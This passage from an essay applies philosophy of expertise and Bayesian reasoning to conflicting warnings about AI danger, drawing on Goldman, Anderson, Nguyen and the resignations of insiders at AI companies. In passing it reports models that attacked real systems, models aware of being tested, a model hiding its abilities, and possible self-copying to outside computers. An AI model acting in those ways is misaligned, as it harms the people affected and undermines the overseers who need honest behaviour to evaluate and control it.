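The reader who puts the chance of danger at 18% should therefore take precautions if a missed danger would be more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The reader who puts it at 69% should take them if a missed danger would be more than 0.45 times as bad. Their disagreement about marketing affects what they should do only when the ratio of the two harms is between these figures. Above 4.5, both should take precautions, though the first reader still thinks the warning is probably false.

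Sceptics reply that people who use this reasoning tend to underestimate F. Emergency precautions can also cause damage. A hospital that rushes to install an untested repair, for example, may shut down the systems it was trying to protect. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a letter from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The chair told financial firms to prepare for more software flaws and faster repairs, but warned that the faster pace could cause "operational and resilience challenges" if firms can't adapt safely.

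Withholding a model also has drawbacks. AISI pointed out that the skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help a defender fix it. Smaller organisations without access to Mythos Preview may therefore have lost some protection.

False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. If several of them convince a reader that a developer warns about 20% of its safe models instead of 2%, the next warning will raise the reader's belief that the model is unsafe to only 18%. A reader who acts only when at least 50% sure would have acted on the same warning before the false alarms, but will now ignore it even if it is true.

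The sceptics' objection is most persuasive when M is enormous. If a missed danger could mean human extinction, the threshold falls close to zero, and almost any warning seems to justify almost any precaution. But warnings can conflict, as when one expert warns that releasing a model will arm attackers and another that withholding it will leave defenders exposed. Both losses could be enormous, so people can't use the size of the loss to choose between the warnings and have to judge how likely each danger is.

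Organisations can avoid much of this problem by taking precautions that are worthwhile even if the warning is false. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended regular security updates, strict controls on who can access a system, and detailed activity logs. These measures also protect against human attackers, so organisations can adopt them without first deciding whether Anthropic's warning was marketing.

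## How non-experts decide whom to believe

Most people who hear conflicting warnings about AI can't test a model or follow the technical arguments, so they have to judge the people giving the warnings. Philosophers have worked out several ways to do this, but all of them are hard to apply to the dispute over how dangerous current and future models are.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Hardwig later wrote that a layperson's trust in an expert must be at least partly blind. Alvin Goldman (2001) was more hopeful in *Experts*. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman thought laypeople could collect similar evidence about experts who disagree, from their arguments, interests, and track records, and from agreement among other experts and other experts' appraisals of them.

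Laypeople usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman considered this a sign, though not proof, of greater expertise. He gave less weight to quick, smooth replies, because a practised debater can produce them without knowing more. Anyone can now use a chatbot to produce such replies within seconds.

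In Tim Hua's dispute with Anthropic over why its models attacked real systems, for example, a reader who understood none of the technical details could still see that the company later came to agree with him.

Agreement among experts is harder to use than it looks. Once expert X has endorsed a claim, the endorsement of expert Y multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true / chance that Y agrees with X if it is false

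If a second expert always copies the first, their agreement gives a non-expert no further evidence that the first is right, just as repeating a news report adds no evidence for it. Goldman showed that the same is true when the second expert agrees only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the first is right or wrong. If the second would agree 80% of the time when the first is right and 40% of the time when the first is wrong, agreement doubles the odds that the first is right. A few independent experts can therefore provide stronger evidence than many who follow someone else.

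In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, C. Thi Nguyen notes an argument from David Coady and Jennifer Lackey that most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data, but their agreement still counts if they had good reasons for choosing which specialists to believe. Their agreement counts because a scientist who chooses carefully is less likely to agree with a specialist who is wrong.

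Nguyen also describes a person who picks trusted advisers because they favour a certain diet. Their unanimous praise is then very weak evidence that the diet is good, even if each of them reached that opinion alone. Safety teams at AI companies probably attract people who already worry about AI, so their agreement that AI is dangerous deserves less weight than the same agreement in a group chosen for other reasons. The same applies to agreement among panellists chosen for their scepticism.

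Degrees, jobs and prizes reflect what other experts think of someone. But a doctorate in machine learning shows that a person can build models, and no qualification certifies skill at estimating whether future models will escape human control. Curi reports that a former Trump adviser wanted the programmer John Carmack to help evaluate AI. Carmack's reputation is good evidence of his programming skill, but much weaker evidence that he could tell whether a model was hiding its abilities.

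On interests, Goldman cited a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues reviewed published research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Companies may fund research mainly on drugs they expect to do well, which could explain part of the gap, but a gap this large is still a reason for caution.

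Goldman advised believing an unbiased expert over a biased one when the two are otherwise equally credible. Few experts in the AI dispute are unbiased, because most people who know the leading models well have worked for a developer, taken money from interested parties or depended on a developer for access. Readers also don't know which way to correct for the bias, because a company could play down danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to look powerful.

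Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence of whether to believe them. His example was a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Only an expert can say today whether it will happen, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check by looking up. Experts who are repeatedly right about such things earn some trust on matters that non-experts can't yet check.

A chatbot's regular users can build up a record of how often its answers are right, but not of how often its developer's safety claims are. They can therefore reasonably use the chatbot more even as they trust the company less. Forecasters have a short and mixed record of predicting what AI will be able to do. Nobody has a record of successfully predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

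*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that clues of this kind won't reliably lead a layperson to a better-justified judgement. That seems too pessimistic for claims about current models, which tests can often settle within months, but it is closer to the truth for claims about models that don't exist yet.

### Judging how experts behave

Elizabeth Anderson proposed a more practical checklist in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She wanted citizens to judge an expert's qualifications, honesty and responsibility, and then to look for a consensus among the experts who pass.

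Anderson ranked qualifications by how closely they relate to the question, so an active researcher in the field counts for more than a scientist from another field. Signs of dishonesty include funding from someone with a stake in the answer and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Responsible experts answer objections, share their data unless they have a good reason not to, and submit their work for peer review before announcing it to the press.

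One of her examples was an argument about evolution. A denier says that no fossils link one species to another, and a palaeontologist replies with a list of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The denier then repeats the original claim. Listeners who know nothing about fossils can tell that the denier hasn't answered.

Anderson argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could easily apply her criteria to global warming. Critics doubt that a high-school education prepares people to find and interpret reviews of scientific research. AI adds further difficulties, because developers often announce safety findings on their own websites on the day they launch a model, before outside researchers have reviewed the findings. Anderson's criteria would count this against the developers. They also withhold data as trade secrets, for reasons a layperson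 can't assess.

Anderson advised laypeople to accept a scientific consensus even if a few scientists dissent. The philosopher Dellsén argues that some dissent can even give laypeople more reason to believe the majority. One possible reason is that visible dissent shows the experts are free to disagree, so their agreement is less likely to be mere conformity.

Anderson advised laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. Experts do not yet agree on how dangerous future models will be, so most readers can reasonably follow this advice, though it would be a mistake to treat suspended judgement as a belief that the probability of danger is zero. A hospital or a legislature still has to act, and can start with precautions that are worthwhile even if the warnings are false.

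### Insiders as witnesses

Employees of AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't, including unreleased models. Two employees resigned in protest in the autumn of 2026.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained new models at Anthropic, left the company on 8 September. He accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He had moved from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety (Philbrick, 2026, *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?*), but he now thought that neither company was acting responsibly. He had spent three years doing research at the two companies (PBS, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

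Philbrick wrote that Anthropic had not commented by the next day. Two of its senior researchers, however, replied in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, as saying Coxon was correct. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

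David Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He called the company's culture "broken" and argued that AI developers needed the rigour of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Both can be true, because a company can keep improving its practices and still be less careful than its products require.

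Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) asks whether Robinson is a reliable narrator. The answer depends on which of his statements is in question. He was in an excellent position to know how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, but he has no special record of predicting disasters.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee as saying that OpenAI looks for problems after release and improves its safeguards in response, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". This is his main argument, and anyone can follow it with little trust, since a company that learns from failures must have some failures. Judging whether they will stay small enough to learn from is much harder.

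Some of Coxon's statements are easier for others to confirm than others. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying that models' awareness of being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Published research by Anthropic and others supports this. He also said that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Outsiders can't check those conversations, though the replies from Hubinger and Marks make the claim more believable. All three had worked at the same company and seen much of the same evidence, so their statements are evidence of what its staff believe but aren't three independent estimates of the danger.

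Axios also reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. Critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Someone who gives up shares gains nothing from a higher valuation, so Coxon's warning is unlikely to have been marketing.

Someone can be sincere and still be wrong. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was only months from runaway self-improvement, which did not happen in that time.

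### Who leaves and who stays

A protest resignation is evidence of recklessness only if it is more likely at a reckless company than at a careful one. Suppose a company has 200 people working on safety. If it is careful, each has a 1% chance of resigning in protest in a given year, and if it is reckless, each has a 3% chance. Even the careful company would have an 87% chance of at least one protest resignation that year. A reader who thought the company equally likely to be careful or reckless, and learned only that someone had resigned in protest, should move from 50% to about 54% for reckless.

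Six protest resignations in a year, however, would be about 14 times as likely at the reckless company, so the reader should raise the probability that the company is reckless to about 93%. This assumes that people decide to resign independently of one another. If one widely reported resignation encourages five colleagues to follow, the six together are much weaker evidence.

OpenAI has lost many safety staff. According to The Next Web, the company has dissolved a series of teams, beginning in May 2024 with the group working on control of superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that group, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names four more people who left senior posts in safety, ethics or alignment in 2026.

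These departures may not all have been protests. The company was also replacing business executives, and people leave jobs for many reasons. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, but Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between those dismissals and Robinson's decision.

People who resign in protest are more worried than the average employee. Those who remain are unrepresentative too, because they have salaries, shares and friends at the company, and anyone who found the work indefensible has probably left or never applied. But current employees have more recent knowledge, since a former employee's goes out of date as new models appear.

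The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio made this problem more pressing on 8 October with *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried, and 20 of those follow his advice. The share of worried researchers falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind and the models are no safer. A later staff survey could then look reassuring only because worried people had left. Including people who had left in the previous year would reduce this distortion.

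Publicity is a poor guide to the strength of a warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had earlier said much the same as Coxon but received far less attention. Readers who had already taken those earlier warnings into account had little reason to become much more worried in September just because Coxon's spread further.

### A claim needs a date

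Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he also judged current models to be low-risk. The two judgements are consistent because they concern different models at different times, but someone who reads only one could take him for an alarmist or a company spokesman.

| Source | Claim | Period |
|---|---|---|
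| Anthropic's August Risk Report | Risk from misalignment is low | Models as of July 2026 |
| Marks | AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad | The next few years |
| Coxon | AI developers believe AI could kill everyone | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | The chance that AI kills everyone is above 10% | The next decade |

Axios introduced the three researchers' warnings by saying that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Hubinger's figure runs to 2036, so a reader who relied on that introduction would have thought the figure covered about four years instead of ten.

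Almost all of a 10% risk over ten years could fall after 2026, because Hubinger's concern was superintelligence, which nobody has built. The risk in 2026 could therefore be far below the 1% or so that an even spread would give, a level few people would call low. For the same reason, a developer's assurance that its current models are low-risk is no evidence that the next ones will be.

Dates also let readers score a claim, though this helps less with extinction. One expert might put the ten-year risk at 10% and another at 0.1%. If humanity survives the ten years, a reader who had found them equally credible should favour the second by only about 53% to 47%, because both had thought survival very likely. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Experts can make their views easier to test by naming milder events they expect along the way, such as a model copying itself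 to outside computers by a certain year.

### When distrust protects itself

Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside evidence. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear other views, perhaps because they get their news from like-minded friends. In an *echo chamber*, members do hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. New information can end an epistemic bubble, but in an echo chamber it may have no effect or even strengthen the group's beliefs.

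His explanation draws on what the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential pre-emption. Suppose a cult leader teaches that alien ghosts control everyone outside the group, and that outsiders will therefore deny that the ghosts exist. When outsiders deny it, they confirm the leader's prediction, and the followers trust the leader more.

The followers are wrong to change their beliefs when outsiders deny the story. Outsiders would deny it almost every time whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A successful prediction supports a theory only if it would probably have failed had the theory been false.

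Nguyen does not think that members of echo chambers are stupid or indifferent to truth. Everyone has to rely on chains of other people, and someone who starts with the wrong beliefs about whom to trust can reason well from there and still become more mistaken. Widespread distrust is also sometimes justified. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of the people around them.

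People on either side of arguments about AI can hold views that stop them from learning anything from the other side. Some believe that every warning from a developer is marketing and every reassurance is a cover-up. Others believe that anyone who plays down the danger is ignorant or paid by the industry. People can check whether they are still treating reports as evidence by naming, before a report comes out, a finding that would make them more worried and one that would make them less worried.

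### Attacks on the evaluators

The people who check AI companies now face this kind of distrust. Critics have singled out some of them, including individuals at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Critics also object to evaluators' ties to the companies.

Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, but this does not settle whether he and the foundation were already talking. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials say that such links are unavoidable in a small field, and that people from the leading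 companies are well suited to judging models.

A general label such as "effective altruist" is less informative than a particular job or marriage because it doesn't show what a person has to gain from a finding, and it covers people who disagree with each other. Critics commonly complain that evaluators share the movement's fears, which would tend to make them exaggerate the danger, or that they are too close to the companies, which would tend to make them play it down. A critic who switches between these complaints can dismiss any result.

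METR's record doesn't clearly support either complaint, since it has accepted several of Anthropic's low risk ratings but has also publicly criticised the company.

Group loyalty may explain why such details change few minds. Nguyen discusses *cultural cognition*, Dan Kahan and Donald Braman's theory that people's cultural values come before their factual beliefs and influence which evidence they take seriously. On this view, someone who dislikes effective altruists or technology companies may reject a report because of who wrote it. An author's group membership can be a reasonable clue when a reader has nothing else to go on, but it is a poor substitute for evidence when the report gives methods and results that other people can check.

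Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Their rivalry would make some of the findings unusually credible, though some people think it also makes the arrangement unlikely. A developer has little to gain from praising a competitor, so if it said a rival's model was safe, that would be hard to dismiss as favouritism. If it reported a danger, readers would need to see the evidence, because the developer would have an obvious motive for finding fault.
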